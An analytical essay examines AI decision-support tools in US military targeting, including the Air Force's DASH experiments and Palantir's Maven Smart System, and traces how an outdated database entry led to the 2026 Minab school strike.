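The first round, in April 2025, produced a claim of "seven-fold" faster decisions. According to Breaking Defense, a mixed American and Canadian staff worked through one scenario without AI and then a similar one with it. The Air Force reported that, with AI, the staff dealt with twice as many problems and found three times as many valid solutions, and that machine errors were about as common as human ones. But the staff had already practised on a similar scenario before they used the AI, so practice may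 explain some of the improvement.

At DASH-2 in July 2025, six companies and a team of Air Force programmers built tools to match weapons to targets. Major General Robert Claude later told reporters that human staff had produced three courses of action in about 16 minutes, while the AI tools had produced ten in roughly eight seconds. Breaking Defense's *Air Force AI writes battle plans faster than humans can* (2025) calculated from these figures that the tools produced 400 times as many plans per minute, although they finished only about 120 times as fast.

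Colonel John Ohlund, who directs the Air Force team behind the series, gave DefenseScoop a much smaller figure for the same round, saying that recommendations came sixteen times faster. A participant estimated that the job took about 10 minutes without AI. The figures may measure different things. TWZ's *Air Force AI Targeting Tests Show Promise, Despite Hallucinations* describes a contest between teams with and without the software, whereas the eight seconds Claude cited are the algorithm's own time. The public accounts don't explain the difference, and anyone who quotes "400 times faster" should know about the lower figure.

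Claude said that the AI's plans "weren't necessarily completely viable". The faults were subtle, such as the wrong kind of sensor for the weather, and a reviewer needs more expertise to catch them than to catch an absurd plan. He expected to need a human in the loop for the foreseeable future to make sure that plans would work. Henley reports in *Air Force experiments with AI, boosts battle management speed and accuracy* that the software was about as accurate as people, which can be consistent with Claude's account because people made mistakes too. Henley adds that in one case, a single correction to an algorithm would have raised the share of valid recommendations from 70% to over 90%. The higher figure is a forecast, since the battle managers used the uncorrected tool.

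The third round, DASH-3, moved on to complete courses of action in September 2025 and brought in operators from Canada and Britain. The problems included planning an airstrike, finding new bases for aircraft whose home airfield had been damaged, and protecting a drifting naval vessel. Henley reports in *Human-machine teaming in battle management* that people typically took around 19 minutes and that the machines were "up to 90%" faster. Of the people's plans, 48% were viable and tactically valid, compared with 97% for the best of the AI tools.

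Ohlund told Breaking Defense that the organisers had deliberately chosen unfamiliar problems and put the crews under stress. He said most participants knew air operations, and one was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare capabilities. They also had to use unclassified stand-ins for the networks and data they knew. The 48% figure is therefore weak evidence of how an experienced staff would do on a job it had trained for.

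The winning tool's developers had also reworked the briefing material beforehand, cleaning up every spreadsheet and translating the narrative parts into a form the software could use. The comparison of planning times doesn't appear to include this human labour. In a war, somebody would have to repeat it whenever the enemy introduced a new jammer. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use.

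The Air Force judged whether the plans were viable, but it also ran the experiment and wants the software. Neither Henley nor Breaking Defense names the judges, gives their criteria or reports whether they knew which plans came from machines. Knowing this could have biased the scores in either direction. A plan that neatly lists fuel, timings and routes may also look more workable than a hurried human one with the same flaw.

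The comparison is also uneven, because it compares the best machine with typical people. Nobody has published the scores of the other tools or of the best human crew. And the top score in a group tends to overstate how good that tool is. Suppose seven tools are equally good, each producing a workable plan 70% of the time, and judges score 20 plans from each. The top tool will score about 83% on average, by luck alone. Luck on that scale can't explain the gap between 48% and 97%, and the best DASH-3 tool probably did do much better than the crews on these problems. But a buyer should expect it to do somewhat worse next time, and should want to see how the other tools did, since one of them may win the contract.

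The plans were also easier to judge than plans in a war. The simulation could not fully include weather, so staff announced closed airfields and delays by hand. Losey reports that Niewood admitted the Air Force does not really know how to put the fog of war into its wargames. A plan that is valid for the situation described in the briefing papers can be useless in the real one.

In a later round in May 2026, the Air Force chained three decisions together in an event called MASH, with different companies' tools passing their results to one another. Captain Adam Sochia, a battle manager, said that a job had taken his team 50 minutes to an hour a week earlier, and that they could now finish five or six in that time. By then his team had a week's practice, and developers were sitting behind the operators and changing the software in response to their complaints. Some of the gain might disappear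 in a headquarters without developers present. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* quotes Ohlund as saying afterwards that data analysis was still under way.

Another round followed in July 2026. The official account, Henley's *DAF accelerates joint C2 with AI, Space Force integration*, gives no speeds or viability scores, but the design sounds better because the organisers changed the rules of engagement during play and set ambiguous problems with no perfect answer. Ohlund said that the future of battle management "isn't just about accelerating our reaction time". Air Force researchers have collected workload and performance data throughout the series, but no full report with a score for each tool appears to be public for any round.

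### Where the saved minutes go

DASH measured how quickly people and software produce plans. A headquarters also has to confirm the target, choose a plan, find the aircraft and pass the orders. Faster planning does not shorten these steps.

In a hypothetical case that uses Claude's planning times, a headquarters takes 60 minutes to get from the first report to the order. Its staff spend 16 of those minutes producing three plans and six reviewing them, at two minutes per plan. Everything else takes the other 38.

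| Minutes spent on | Staff produce three plans | AI produces ten, staff review all | AI produces ten, staff review three |
|---|---|---|---|
| Producing plans | 16 | 0.1 | 0.1 |
| Reviewing plans | 6 | 20 | 6 |
| Everything else | 38 | 38 | 38 |
| Total (rounded) | 60 | 58 | 44 |

If the staff review as many plans as before, the cycle falls to about 44 minutes. The planning step is 120 times faster, but the whole cycle is only 1.36 times faster. Even instant planning would barely improve on that. The steps that aren't sped up limit the overall gain, a principle computer scientists call Amdahl's law after Gene Amdahl, who made the point about computers in 1967.

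If the staff review all ten plans, they lose 14 of the 16 minutes they had gained and save less than two. They may still get a better plan, because ten options are more likely than three to include a good one. The chance of a better plan is a good reason to buy the software, even if the decision cycle is barely faster.

Two minutes per plan is a guess, and several officers could review plans at the same time. But ten plans is also a small number. In DASH-2, two companies' tools each generated more than 6,000 solutions to about 20 problems in an hour, or about 300 per problem. At two minutes each, one officer would need ten hours to read the solutions to a single problem. In practice, the software ranks them and people look at the top few, so the ranking largely determines which plan they choose.

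Sochia's description of his team doing five or six jobs in the time of one should be read with similar care. The team handled more work per hour, which is valuable when many targets appear at once. But this doesn't show that any particular attack reached the enemy sooner, because his description doesn't cover approvals or flying times.

The obvious answer is to automate the other steps too, and MASH was a move in that direction. But as the automated steps get shorter, the steps left to people take up a larger share of the total time. Eventually the only way to go faster is to shorten or remove the human check, and by then the programme has created considerable pressure to do so.

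### When speed matters

A commander can tell whether a faster cycle is worth having by comparing the time the threat allows with the time taken by the slowest necessary human step. The time the threat allows runs from the first sign of it to the last moment when a response would still help, minus the time the weapon needs to reach the target. A human step is necessary, however slow it is, if the law requires a person to perform it or if nobody could meet the five conditions without it. Verifying the target is the usual example.

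Suppose the slowest such step is a 15-minute check of the target, part of the 38 minutes in the table. If the target is an ammunition depot that will still be there tomorrow, the commander has many hours to act. The only benefit of cutting 16 minutes from the cycle is then more time for checking.

If the target is a launcher that will leave in 50 minutes, leaving aside the weapon's flight time, there is ample time for the check but not for the full 60-minute cycle. Automation is worth having here because it can cut the cycle to 44 minutes. If the staff insist on reading all ten plans, however, the cycle takes 58 minutes and the launcher escapes. Decision-support software has its strongest case in this middle range, where there is time for the human step but the rest of the work is too slow.

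An officer facing the missile at sea has 17 seconds to respond, which is too little time to verify much. Faster planning software won't help. The navy can authorise the machine in advance to fire under set conditions, keep the ship out of the missile's range, or accept the risk.

The commander should also ask whether the enemy or their own side set the deadline. The officer in the earlier example was short of time because her own side had put 240 targets in her queue for one shift, and a shorter queue would have given her more time than any software.

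Earlier detection can sometimes extend even a real deadline. A radar on an aircraft at 3,000 metres could detect the missile while it was still below the ship's horizon, about 235 kilometres away in good conditions. The crew would then have roughly four minutes before they had to fire.

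## Delegating observation and orientation

Earlier detection gives an officer more time, but she can only use it to assess the information she is shown. In the US military, that information increasingly comes from the Maven Smart System, which gathers the observations and does much of the orienting before she sees it. She can have authority, time and the power to refuse, and still lack knowledge because of how the software gathered or interpreted the observations.

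### Who uses Maven

The Pentagon started Project Maven in 2017 to apply AI to drone video. Google was an early partner but withdrew in 2018 after its employees protested, and Palantir took over. According to *What Is Maven Smart System, and What Does It Do?*, a guide from the Washington think tank CSIS, drones over Iraq and Afghanistan had recorded more video than analysts could watch. Without machine analysis, much of what sensors collect would go unexamined. An executive of the satellite company Maxar estimated in 2022 that one analyst would need 85 years to review a single day of its images.

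The Maven Smart System had about 50,000 users in January 2026 and more than 100,000 by September, according to a Pentagon official quoted by Harper (2026) in *More than 100K personnel use Maven Smart System*. Katrina Manson, a reporter who wrote a book about the project, told Hendrix (2026), in *Project Maven and the Age of AI Warfare*, that every US combatant command uses it. Vincent (2026), in *Marine Corps moves to expand Maven Smart System account access*, reports that Marine Corps organisations at every level must now give authorised staff an account, under an arrangement dating to 1 October. Harper (2026), in *Coast Guard’s updated Force Design plan includes Maven Smart System*, reported in November that the Coast Guard is also pursuing the system. Rozouvan (2026), in *NATO's JFC Norfolk to receive Palantir's Maven Smart System*, describes a roll-out across NATO. ExecutiveGov (2026)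 lists logistics, readiness and budgeting among the system's other uses.

Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, credits Maven with helping American forces strike 13,000 targets in 38 days of the 2026 war with Iran, or about one every four minutes. That figure doesn't show how many of the targets the software found or how many were correctly identified, and Manson cautions that AI isn't necessarily the reason for the pace.

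### From sensor to screen

A water lorry with a long cylindrical tank, parked behind a warehouse at dawn, can look rather like a missile launcher from above. Public accounts describe the main steps Maven would take to process it, but few of the settings. Developer documentation for Gotham, another Palantir product, is more specific, but Maven's settings may differ.

The platform begins by taking in data. CSIS reports that US Central Command's version drew on 179 sources in 2024, and UA.News' *US Marine Corps opens Maven to all units* relays an official figure of about 6 million pages of text a day. Even at that volume, what the platform takes in depends on where and when people decided to fly the drones. If one district gets forty flights a week and its neighbour gets two, the map will probably show more launchers in the first, even if both contain the same number. The drone that photographs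 the lorry passes at 05:40, more than two hours before anyone comes for water, so its images show no one collecting it.

A computer-vision model picks out objects, and the software draws a yellow box around each potential target. CSIS stresses that people validate the labels. But a launcher the model missed has no box to check, so this validation catches false alarms but not misses. A unit can estimate its misses only if people also examine a random sample of the images that the software did not flag. If they find no launchers in 300 such images, they can be 95% confident that no more than about 1% of the remaining unflagged images contain one, which could still mean about 500 images out of 50,000.

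To classify an object, the model chooses from a list of labels that people wrote. If the list includes launchers but not water tankers, the model has to give a water tanker some other label. Maven's models learned from millions of labelled images, according to Tom's Hardware's *Pentagon formalizes Palantir's Maven AI as a core military system* (2026). Newsmax's *Pentagon to Use Palantir AI as Core Military System* (2026), which carries a Reuters report, says they identify objects including military vehicles, buildings and weapons stockpiles.

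Even with an accurate model, the chance that a label is correct depends on how common the target is. Suppose a model draws a yellow box around each vehicle it labels a launcher, and it labels 90% of launchers correctly and 1% of other vehicles wrongly. In a desert where 50 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, it draws 45 correct boxes and about 100 wrong ones, so roughly three in ten are right. In a city where only 5 of 10,000 vehicles are launchers, about one box in twenty-three is right, although the boxes look the same.

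Next, the platform matches the object to its existing records, which means determining whether this is the vehicle that a radar detected on Tuesday and how the warehouse is listed in the database. Palantir's *Foundry platform summary for LLMs* uses the word "ontology" for the layer that maps data to real-world concepts, and Palantir advertises it as a "full-fidelity" representation. An ontology can hold only the kinds of facts that its builders provided for. If a building's record has fields for size, owner and military use but none for who walks in on a weekday morning, a soldier who knows the answer has nowhere obvious to put it. Gotham's documentation lists a "valid time" for each piece of target intelligence, while a confidence value and a source are optional. Somebody could therefore attach a report that the warehouse holds missiles without recording its source.

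The ranking depends on choices that people made earlier. According to Palantir's documentation, a high-priority target list in Gotham gives each type of target a priority and a sub-priority. If launchers come first, a lorry that the model mislabels as a launcher ranks above fifty correctly labelled tanks. Errors that make objects look dangerous also move them up the list, so these errors will be overrepresented at the top.

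Finally the officer sees a map, with yellow outlines for potential targets and blue ones for friendly forces and no-strike zones. Neither CSIS nor Tom's Hardware mentions a marking for unchecked buildings. Without one, an unchecked building looks the same as one that somebody has checked and found empty. The officer selects the lorry, and the software compares the available aircraft by distance, fuel and time to strike. The people who scheduled the flight, wrote the label list, set the minimum score, described the warehouse and ranked the priorities have already shaped her view of the lorry, possibly without ever seeing it.

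### How the picture limits its user

*Automating the OODA loop in the age of intelligent machines* cites the computer scientist Stuart Russell, who argues that software has power over its users when it selects what they see without disclosing what it rejected, because it then controls what they have to think about. An officer can dispute a bad label, but she can't assess an image the software never showed her.

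Putting everything on one map can also hide disagreements between sources. Stanley says that Maven has replaced "six, eight, ten" separate systems, between which people used to carry detections by hand. Drew Cukor, the retired Marine colonel who ran the project, recalled that analysts spent 97% of their time collecting data and 3% analysing it. The figures are surely rhetorical, but the old arrangement did waste analysts' time. However, an analyst with two systems open could notice when they disagreed. The software behind a single map has to settle the disagreement before it draws a symbol, and nobody learns of the conflict unless the map displays it.

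Fewer people now look at the evidence, too. CSIS quotes an assessment of exercises in 2023 and 2024 in which a targeting cell of about 20 people matched one that had needed more than 2,000 in the Iraq war. Losing the clerical work that some of those 2,000 did matters little, but others were in a position to say that a report looked odd. Manson told Hendrix that much of Cukor's fight was to bypass the intelligence staff and deliver AI straight to operations. Operators get information sooner that way, but they may lose a separate group of people whose job was to question it.

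*Losing the Loop* (Annett and Giordano, 2026) describes how a system's picture of the battlefield can confirm itself. The system ranks, frames and narrows what the commander sees before a strike, then reports on the strike using the same data. In the lorry's case, a drone films a burnt vehicle after the attack. The software records a destroyed launcher and lowers its estimate of enemy launchers by one, and an engineer may even add the image to the training set as a confirmed example. Boyd drew an arrow from action back to observation so that the results of an action would expose a wrong guess, but here the software uses that guess to interpret the results. The paper offers an argument without measurements, so how often this happens is unknown. An armed force can prevent it by sending a person or a different sensor to find out what the vehicle was.

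### Johnson's argument

One response would be to let machines handle small tactical questions and keep them away from strategy. James Johnson, a lecturer in strategic studies, argued in 2022 that this won't work. His argument has many strands, but its core runs roughly as follows:

1. War is non-linear: the enemy reacts, and small causes can have very large effects.
2. Machine learning depends on past data, which is sparse for the events that matter most, such as nuclear crises.
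3. Orientation draws on experience, culture, emotion and abductive reasoning (inferring the best explanation of something puzzling), which machines lack.
4. In practice the line between a machine's prediction and a person's judgement blurs.
5. Tactical choices have strategic effects.
6. So confining AI to tactics will not contain its effects, and people become more important at every level of command.

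It is hard to deny that war is non-linear, but human forecasters fail in chaos as well. Johnson concedes this, claiming only that experience and emotion give people a "sporting chance". The degree of chaos also varies. Nobody can predict how a government will respond to the loss of a ship, but a computer can predict a missile's path fairly well for the next ten seconds.

The shortage of data is a better argument, but it is a reason to distrust generals as well as machines. No country has fought a war in which both sides used nuclear weapons, so a model of one would have to learn from simulations, which contain their designers' beliefs about how an enemy would behave. No general has fought such a war either. Generals have exercises, history books and experience of other crises, and a language model can also learn from at least the history books. To show that the machine deserves less trust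 than the general, Johnson needs the claim about abductive reasoning.

### What Petrov did

Johnson's example of an officer who overrode a machine is Stanislav Petrov, a lieutenant colonel in the Soviet air defence forces. Petrov was on duty on 26 September 1983 when a satellite warning system reported an American missile launch and then four more. He correctly told his superiors that it was a false alarm; the satellites had detected sunlight reflected from clouds. Johnson writes that Petrov overrode a "launch directive", which overstates the machine's role. The system gave a warning, and people far above Petrov held the authority to launch.

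In interviews years later, Petrov said he had expected a real American attack to begin with far more than five missiles. He also knew the system was new, and radar operators had seen nothing.

Some made-up figures show why this was good reasoning. Suppose a real attack comes on one night in 100,000 and always triggers the alarm, while a false alarm comes on one night in 1,000. Over 100,000 nights there will be one real alarm and 100 false ones, so the chance that any given alarm is real is about 1%. If one real attack in 20 would open with so few missiles, but half of all false alarms show that few, the chance that this alarm is real falls to about one in 1,000.

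A computer could do this calculation faster. But Petrov also thought that the number of missiles mattered, and he thought of a second explanation, that the sensor was wrong. The warning system could not consider either. His reasoning was abductive and drew on his general idea of how governments start wars, which satellites could not supply.

Stanislav Petrov's correct dismissal of a false missile warning in September 1983 doesn't prove that people catch such errors reliably. His case is well known because he was right, and there is no list of the officers who dismissed a true warning or believed a false one. He later said that he had not been certain. Human orientation had failed earlier that month, when Soviet air defence commanders mistook a Korean airliner for an American spy plane and one of their pilots shot it down, killing 269 people. Together, the two cases suggest that a person who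 can bring in knowledge from outside the system may catch an error that the system can't represent, but they don't show how likely this is.

### What better models change

Johnson was writing about narrow machine learning models, which learn one task from a fixed set of data and are then "static, pre-defined, and isolated". Maven still uses models like that to find vehicles, but it also uses large language models. His description fits these badly because they can use information supplied after their training ended. CSIS describes one Maven tool that lets users analyse documents they have just uploaded, and another that builds assistants with access to an organisation's own information.

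The argument that humans should handle orientation because machines fail in new situations has also been weakening quickly. The best tool in the Air Force's DASH-3 experiment beat the human crews on unfamiliar problems, though with data that its developers had prepared. The official account of the harder July 2026 round gives no scores, so outsiders cannot yet tell how well these tools cope with a live enemy who is trying to surprise them.

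Even a capable model can lack the data it needs. It may flag that a photograph is nine years old and recommend getting a new one, but it can't work out from the old photograph what people built there last year.

Better models can only partly solve the problem of deception. They will recognise more dummy launchers, but the enemy will respond with better dummies. Johnson mentions that militia fighters used off-the-shelf software in 2009 to intercept video from American Predator drones. An enemy who can watch the feed can learn what the other side sees and plan deceptions around it. If the only evidence is an image of a scene the enemy staged, a better model may just give the wrong answer with more confidence.

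Delegation also raises the question of whose aims count. Johnson asks which interests are worth soldiers' lives and when a state should de-escalate. Somebody with authority has to make these choices and answer for them. A language model can write a sensible answer to either question, perhaps a better one than a tired colonel would, but no improvement in the model gives it that authority.

Changing the model also changes the orientation. Anthropic's Claude supplied Maven's language-model functions until the Pentagon ordered its suppliers to remove Claude because of a dispute over limits on the model's use. Staff who have learned where one model tends to go wrong will have to learn this again for its replacement.

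### Can anyone confine AI to tactics?

Johnson's conclusion depends mostly on the blurred line and the strategic effects, and these survive better models.

He explains the blur mainly by psychology and organisation. People under pressure hand over their thinking, and automation bias leads them to accept a machine's output without enough checking. The blur also has a purely technical cause, which is that the machine's predictions already contain some human judgement. In the usual division of labour, the machine predicts what is there and a person judges what it is worth. But an engineer who lowers the minimum score for a yellow box accepts more false alarms in order to find a few more launchers. That choice depends on how bad each kind of mistake would be, and the engineer makes it before any officer sees the prediction. Better models probably make the psychological blur worse, because people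 have good reason to check a reliable source less often.

Most tactical decisions don't have strategic effects, so Johnson goes too far in writing that they "invariably" do. Rerouting a fuel convoy, for example, rarely affects foreign relations. His argument needs only the weaker premise that nobody can reliably tell in advance which decisions will have strategic effects. If only one strike in 5,000 had strategic consequences, a campaign of 13,000 strikes would have a 93% chance of including at least one that did. Software that raises the number of strikes raises that chance too, even if each strike is as careful as before.

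The shared map also brings the levels of command closer together. General Charles Krulak of the US Marine Corps coined the phrase "strategic corporal" for a junior leader whose choices have political consequences. Johnson also expects "tactical generals", who can watch the corporal's target from another continent and will be tempted to take over. Taking over would damage mission command, in which a superior sets the aim and leaves the means to subordinates, and would give the corporal less practice at making decisions for when the communications link fails.

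Johnson is right that the word "tactical" makes a poor boundary. His further claim that people become more important is less helpful, because he expects the burden on junior leaders to be too great, and making a task more important doesn't make people better at it. A more practical boundary for delegation would depend on the consequences if the machine's picture of the situation is wrong. A machine can count lorries at a depot with little supervision if the count only affects a fuel estimate, but somebody needs to know how the machine produced the count if it supports an attack.

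### Machines that widen the picture

The opposite view is that software can improve orientation by offering explanations that a commander would not have considered. Sean Batir, a former technology chief for Maven, told Manson that language models help analysts interpret an enemy's intent and find patterns across thousands of detections. Staffs need this help because, when tired, they tend to settle on one explanation and collect support for it. A language model can produce five alternatives in a few seconds, without the fear of losing a promotion that can keep an officer from contradicting a general.

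Richards Heuer, a CIA analyst, developed a method for this long before language models existed. In analysis of competing hypotheses, the analyst lists several explanations and asks how well each piece of evidence fits every one of them. For the lorry, the result might look like this:

| Evidence | Missile launcher | Water tanker | Decoy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Long cylinder on a lorry, seen from above | Fits | Fits | Fits |
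| Parked behind a warehouse at dawn | Fits | Fits | Fits |
| Warm engine | Fits | Fits | Fits poorly |
| No escort vehicles nearby | Fits poorly | Fits | Fits |
| People filling containers from it at 08:00 | Does not fit | Fits | Does not fit |

An officer who considered only "launcher" would count the first three rows as confirmation. But the shape and the parking place fit all the possibilities equally well, so they don't help her choose among them. She doesn't yet have the row that would settle the matter.

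A model could draw up this table, and it would sometimes list the water tanker when the staff had not thought of it. But it has to base the rival explanations on the original evidence. If a classifier wrongly labels an image "missile launcher" and a language model receives only that label, the model can offer three theories about why a launcher is there. The theories would appear to differ but would all repeat the classifier's mistake. A model can also produce rivals so weak that the first explanation looks stronger than it should.

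CSIS describes Maven tools that suggest courses of action and next steps, but mentions none that shows an officer the strongest argument against a label. If the Pentagon built such a tool, it could test it on past cases where the truth is now known, counting how often the argument changed an analyst's mind and how often the change was right. Without the second count, a tool that only made analysts hesitate would look like a success.

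### Checks before relying on the picture

An officer should be able to find out when a sensor last observed the thing she is looking at. That date is easy to confuse with others, such as the date its record was last edited. Palantir (2023) describes a log that lists each change to a target's record, such as a move from one column to another, but a record edited yesterday can rest on a photograph from years ago. A symbol that combines several reports should show the age of the oldest one that matters. The acceptable age depends on how quickly the fact can change. A bridge stays in the same place for decades, but a lorry that can drive at 60 kilometres an hour could be anywhere within 20 kilometres after twenty minutes, an area of more than 1,200 square kilometres. A building's use can change faster than a bridge's location but more slowly than a lorry's, and such changes are easy to overlook,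 as the strike on a school at Minab in Iran showed.

She also needs the source, and enough detail to see whether two reports go back to the same person or the same image. Staff will leave an optional field blank on the busiest days, so a platform should require the source for anything that supports an attack. For a machine's label, the source includes the model's version and its recent error rate. Somebody has to keep measuring that rate after delivery, which may not happen. KJZZ's *The Pentagon's guidelines for "responsible AI" aren't always followed, report shows* (2026) describes a survey by the Government Accountability Office, the US Congress's watchdog, of officials on ten military AI projects. Officials on three of the projects did not know whether anyone would continuously monitor their system once it was in use. Ten is a small sample from more than 300 projects, and some were at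 an early stage.

A competing interpretation should come from a person or a separate model that did not produce the first one and can see the original evidence. It needs only a sentence or two. An analyst who reads "This is a water tanker, and the warehouse is a food store" can return to the image with a better question than "is this a launcher?"

The officer can then name the one fact that would change her assessment, which here is whether people come to the lorry for water. If she can't think of such a fact, she has probably stopped testing her assessment. Otherwise, she should ask how long it would take to find out. A drone that returns at eight o'clock will settle the matter. If the commander isn't willing to wait, the record should show what they still did not know when they decided.

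## The Minab school strike: an out-of-date picture that no check caught

On 28 February 2026, the first day of the American and Israeli war on Iran, two Tomahawk missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh elementary school in Minab, a city in southern Iran, during lessons. More than 150 people died, most of them children. The school had once stood inside a naval compound of the Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps (IRGC), and the main American targeting database still listed it as a military facility.

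The Pentagon has investigated the strike but has not published its findings. Nearly everything the public knows about how the school became a target comes from officials who spoke anonymously to Bloomberg, CNN or The New York Times. Their accounts don't fully agree, and some of the officials may have preferred one culprit to another.

### From naval compound to target list

The school stands next to the base of an IRGC missile brigade that defends Iran's southern coast, according to Amnesty International's *Amnestys research on the airstrike on the Minab school* (2026). Its pupils included children of IRGC personnel and children from poor local families. Satellite images from 2013 show the school and the base in one compound. The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) reports that images from 2016 show a fence between them and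 a separate entrance for the school. *Inside the U.S. ‘kill chain’ that destroyed an Iranian school*, a Bloomberg report in the Los Angeles Times, dates the end of the building work to 2017 and describes a 2018 image that shows brightly painted walls, a football pitch and play markings on the ground.

At least one American, an intelligence analyst, noticed the changes and in 2019 typed a remark about them into a digital tool, but the tool had no link to MIDB, the official database that American forces use to develop targets. This detail comes from unnamed people familiar with the inquiry, cited in another Bloomberg story, *U.S. analyst’s missed remark surfaced in inquiry into deadly Iran school strike* (Los Angeles Times, 2026). Staff reviewed the same building several more times over the following years, but nobody updated its MIDB entry. MIDB dates from the 1980s and often relies on people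 entering updates by hand, and its replacement is years behind schedule.

In the last days of February 2026, the Trump administration demanded an overwhelming opening assault. That left Central Command (Centcom), the American headquarters for the Middle East, little time to finalise its targets. The IRGC's navy was high on the target list. The school went into Maven with its old classification and came out among the recommended targets for the first day. In earlier wars, staff had taken hours to prepare lists of proposed targets and assess how each served the operation's aims. Officials involved in the inquiry told Bloomberg that Maven condensed much of this work into several minutes. American forces hit more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours.

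Centcom also had a civilian-harm team. Such teams map the civilian surroundings of a target, assess how many people are likely to be there, and suggest less risky ways to attack. The Biden administration had built them up after a drone strike killed ten civilians in Kabul in August 2021. Pete Hegseth, the defence secretary, dismantled most of them, and Centcom's went from ten people to one. Nobody on the team reviewed the school, which the officials blamed on both the cuts and a separate decision to leave the team out of planning. These reviews were routine by then, though never compulsory. One might still have missed the mistake, because a reviewer who trusted the database would have taken the school for a naval facility and looked for civilians near it.

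### Counting the dead

Iranian authorities first reported at least 175 dead, a figure Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) repeated in March. In early April the prosecutor in Minab gave a final toll of 156. DeCamp's *Pentagon Plans To Withhold Report on Minab School Massacre Past Midterms* (2026) lists the dead as 120 pupils, 26 teachers, seven parents, a bus driver, a technician from a nearby clinic and the unborn child of a teacher. Airwars, a group that documents civilian deaths, later identified 157 people by name, 123 of them children. An Associated Press passage in Airwars' *As the Pentagon stays quiet, AP reconstructs a US strike* gives the group's range as 157 to 168.

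The death toll probably fell from 175 because identifying bodies after an explosion is slow. Some of the other differences come from careless retelling. The Associated Press account that Gulf News published as *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* gives Iranian state media's figure of 168 as the total killed, but The New Arab gives it as the number of children killed and adds 14 teachers. Several accounts also call the place a girls' school, although the prosecutor counted 73 boys among the dead pupils.

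### Whose mistake?

The first explanation came on 11 March, when The New York Times (2026) reported a preliminary military finding that the United States was responsible and that outdated targeting information may have caused the error. A week later, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) cited former military officials and people familiar with parts of the campaign, who described the base as a "deliberate" target, one that planners choose well in advance. Human reviewers normally check such targets again 24 to 48 hours before a strike. On this account, AI mostly helps to find unknown or moving targets. Albergotti added that AI would have been unlikely to make this mistake, since a simple internet search could have found the school. Reuters had found it in Iranian business listings.

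He was right that people created the wrong entry and failed to correct it. His claim about AI is true only of a system that uses information from outside the database.

In July, three unnamed sources told CNN that senior officers had received messages that the intelligence behind the target list was years old and "needed to be re-vetted" (Reed, 2026, *US Commanders ‘Bypassed Warnings’ on School Massacre*). They said the officers approved the targets anyway. Two of the sources used the word "expediency", according to CNN's text on the website of the Californian television station KEYT. The New Arab reports that the warnings were part of the platform the Pentagon uses to develop its targets.

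In September, officials from the internal inquiry told Bloomberg that some Centcom staff had relied too much on Maven, expecting it to flag old or inconsistent intelligence. The officials could not explain why the staff expected this.

The July and September accounts are hard to reconcile. In the July account, the system gave warnings that senior officers ignored, while in the September account, staff waited for warnings that never came. Both could be true if the warnings were in the targeting database but did not carry over into Maven, or if they reached only senior officers, but this is a guess. The difference matters for blame because the July account points to commanders who knew of the problem, while the September account points to training and design.

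A Palantir spokesperson told Bloomberg that the company is not responsible for the underlying data or for identifying deficiencies in it, and that there is no evidence its software caused the error. In a narrow sense this may well be correct, because software that accurately displays a wrong entry has not malfunctioned. But after the strike, Palantir added functions that re-examine the intelligence behind a target and flag inconsistencies, and a person familiar with the work said they had already caught some anomalies. So the check was technically possible, though the Pentagon may not have asked for it earlier.

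In none of these accounts does a machine choose to attack a school. The New Indian Express' *How an AI-assisted ‘Kill Chain’ led to the Minab school strike* makes this point and cites Admiral Brad Cooper, Centcom's commander, as saying that people kept final authority over what to attack and when.

The inquiry could settle much of this. Its investigators submitted their findings to Centcom in April. In October, Bloomberg reported that Hegseth's advisers meant to withhold them until after the 3 November elections at the earliest (*Pentagon plans to hold report on Iran school strike past November midterms*, The Straits Times). Draft defence bills in both houses of Congress contained language to force the Pentagon to release the findings. As of 4 December 2026, it does not appear to have released the full report.

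### Where the loop broke

The failures run through nearly the whole of Boyd's loop, and most of the evidence for them is anonymous.

| Part of the loop | What went wrong | Who says so |
|---|---|---|
| Observation | Targeting officials used imagery that nobody had updated in seven years | The New York Times, as the Los Angeles Times reports |
| Observation to orientation | The analyst's 2019 remark never reached the targeting database | Unnamed people familiar with the inquiry, to Bloomberg |
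| Orientation | The entry still described an IRGC facility, and some staff expected Maven to flag such errors | Unnamed officials from the inquiry, to Bloomberg |
| Decision | Senior officers bypassed warnings about old data | Three unnamed sources, to CNN |
| Decision | No civilian-harm specialist reviewed the target | Unnamed officials from the inquiry, to Bloomberg |
| Action to observation | Centcom restricted what investigators learned, and nobody ordered the usual full intelligence review | Unnamed sources, to CNN |

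Action itself is missing from the table because it worked. The missiles were accurate, and accuracy was no help to anyone in the building.

The last row is easy to overlook because it concerns events after the deaths. American forces normally assess the results of a notable strike in three phases. The Jerusalem Post's *Pentagon delayed intelligence review into Iran school strike*, which summarises CNN's reporting, says that staff finished the first two within a week. In the third, analysts review all the available intelligence to explain what happened. Nobody had ordered this phase by early July. One source gave the respectable reason that it could not run alongside an independent investigation. Another said that Centcom had "locked down" the interviews with those involved. Commanders still bombing Iran therefore could not learn from those interviews, although other entries in the database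 may have been just as old.

### Many reviewers, one record

According to Bloomberg, a target passes through intelligence analysts, imagery specialists, targeting staff, lawyers, operational commanders and launch crews. Each additional reviewer makes a disaster much less likely if a mistake has to get past all of them separately.

Extra reviews help catch errors only if the reviewers have separate evidence. A lawyer may ask whether an IRGC naval facility is a lawful target and correctly answer yes. A planner may ask whether hitting it would help cripple the IRGC's navy, and also correctly answer yes. The launch crew checks that the coordinates match the order. Each of them can do the job well and still miss that the building has been misidentified, because each takes the identification as given.

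The no-strike list exists to protect places such as schools and hospitals, but it offers little independent check on the target list. Under the Pentagon's targeting doctrine, MIDB is the national database for both, so an officer who compares them is mostly checking MIDB against itself.

A hypothetical example illustrates why reviewers need separate evidence. Suppose a reviewer with a current photograph spots 60% of wrong entries. Five such reviewers, each with separate evidence, would all miss the same error only about 1% of the time. But if the five see only the entry, and three in four wrong entries contain nothing suspicious, they will miss at least 75% of the errors however skilled they are, compared with 40% for one reviewer with a current photograph.

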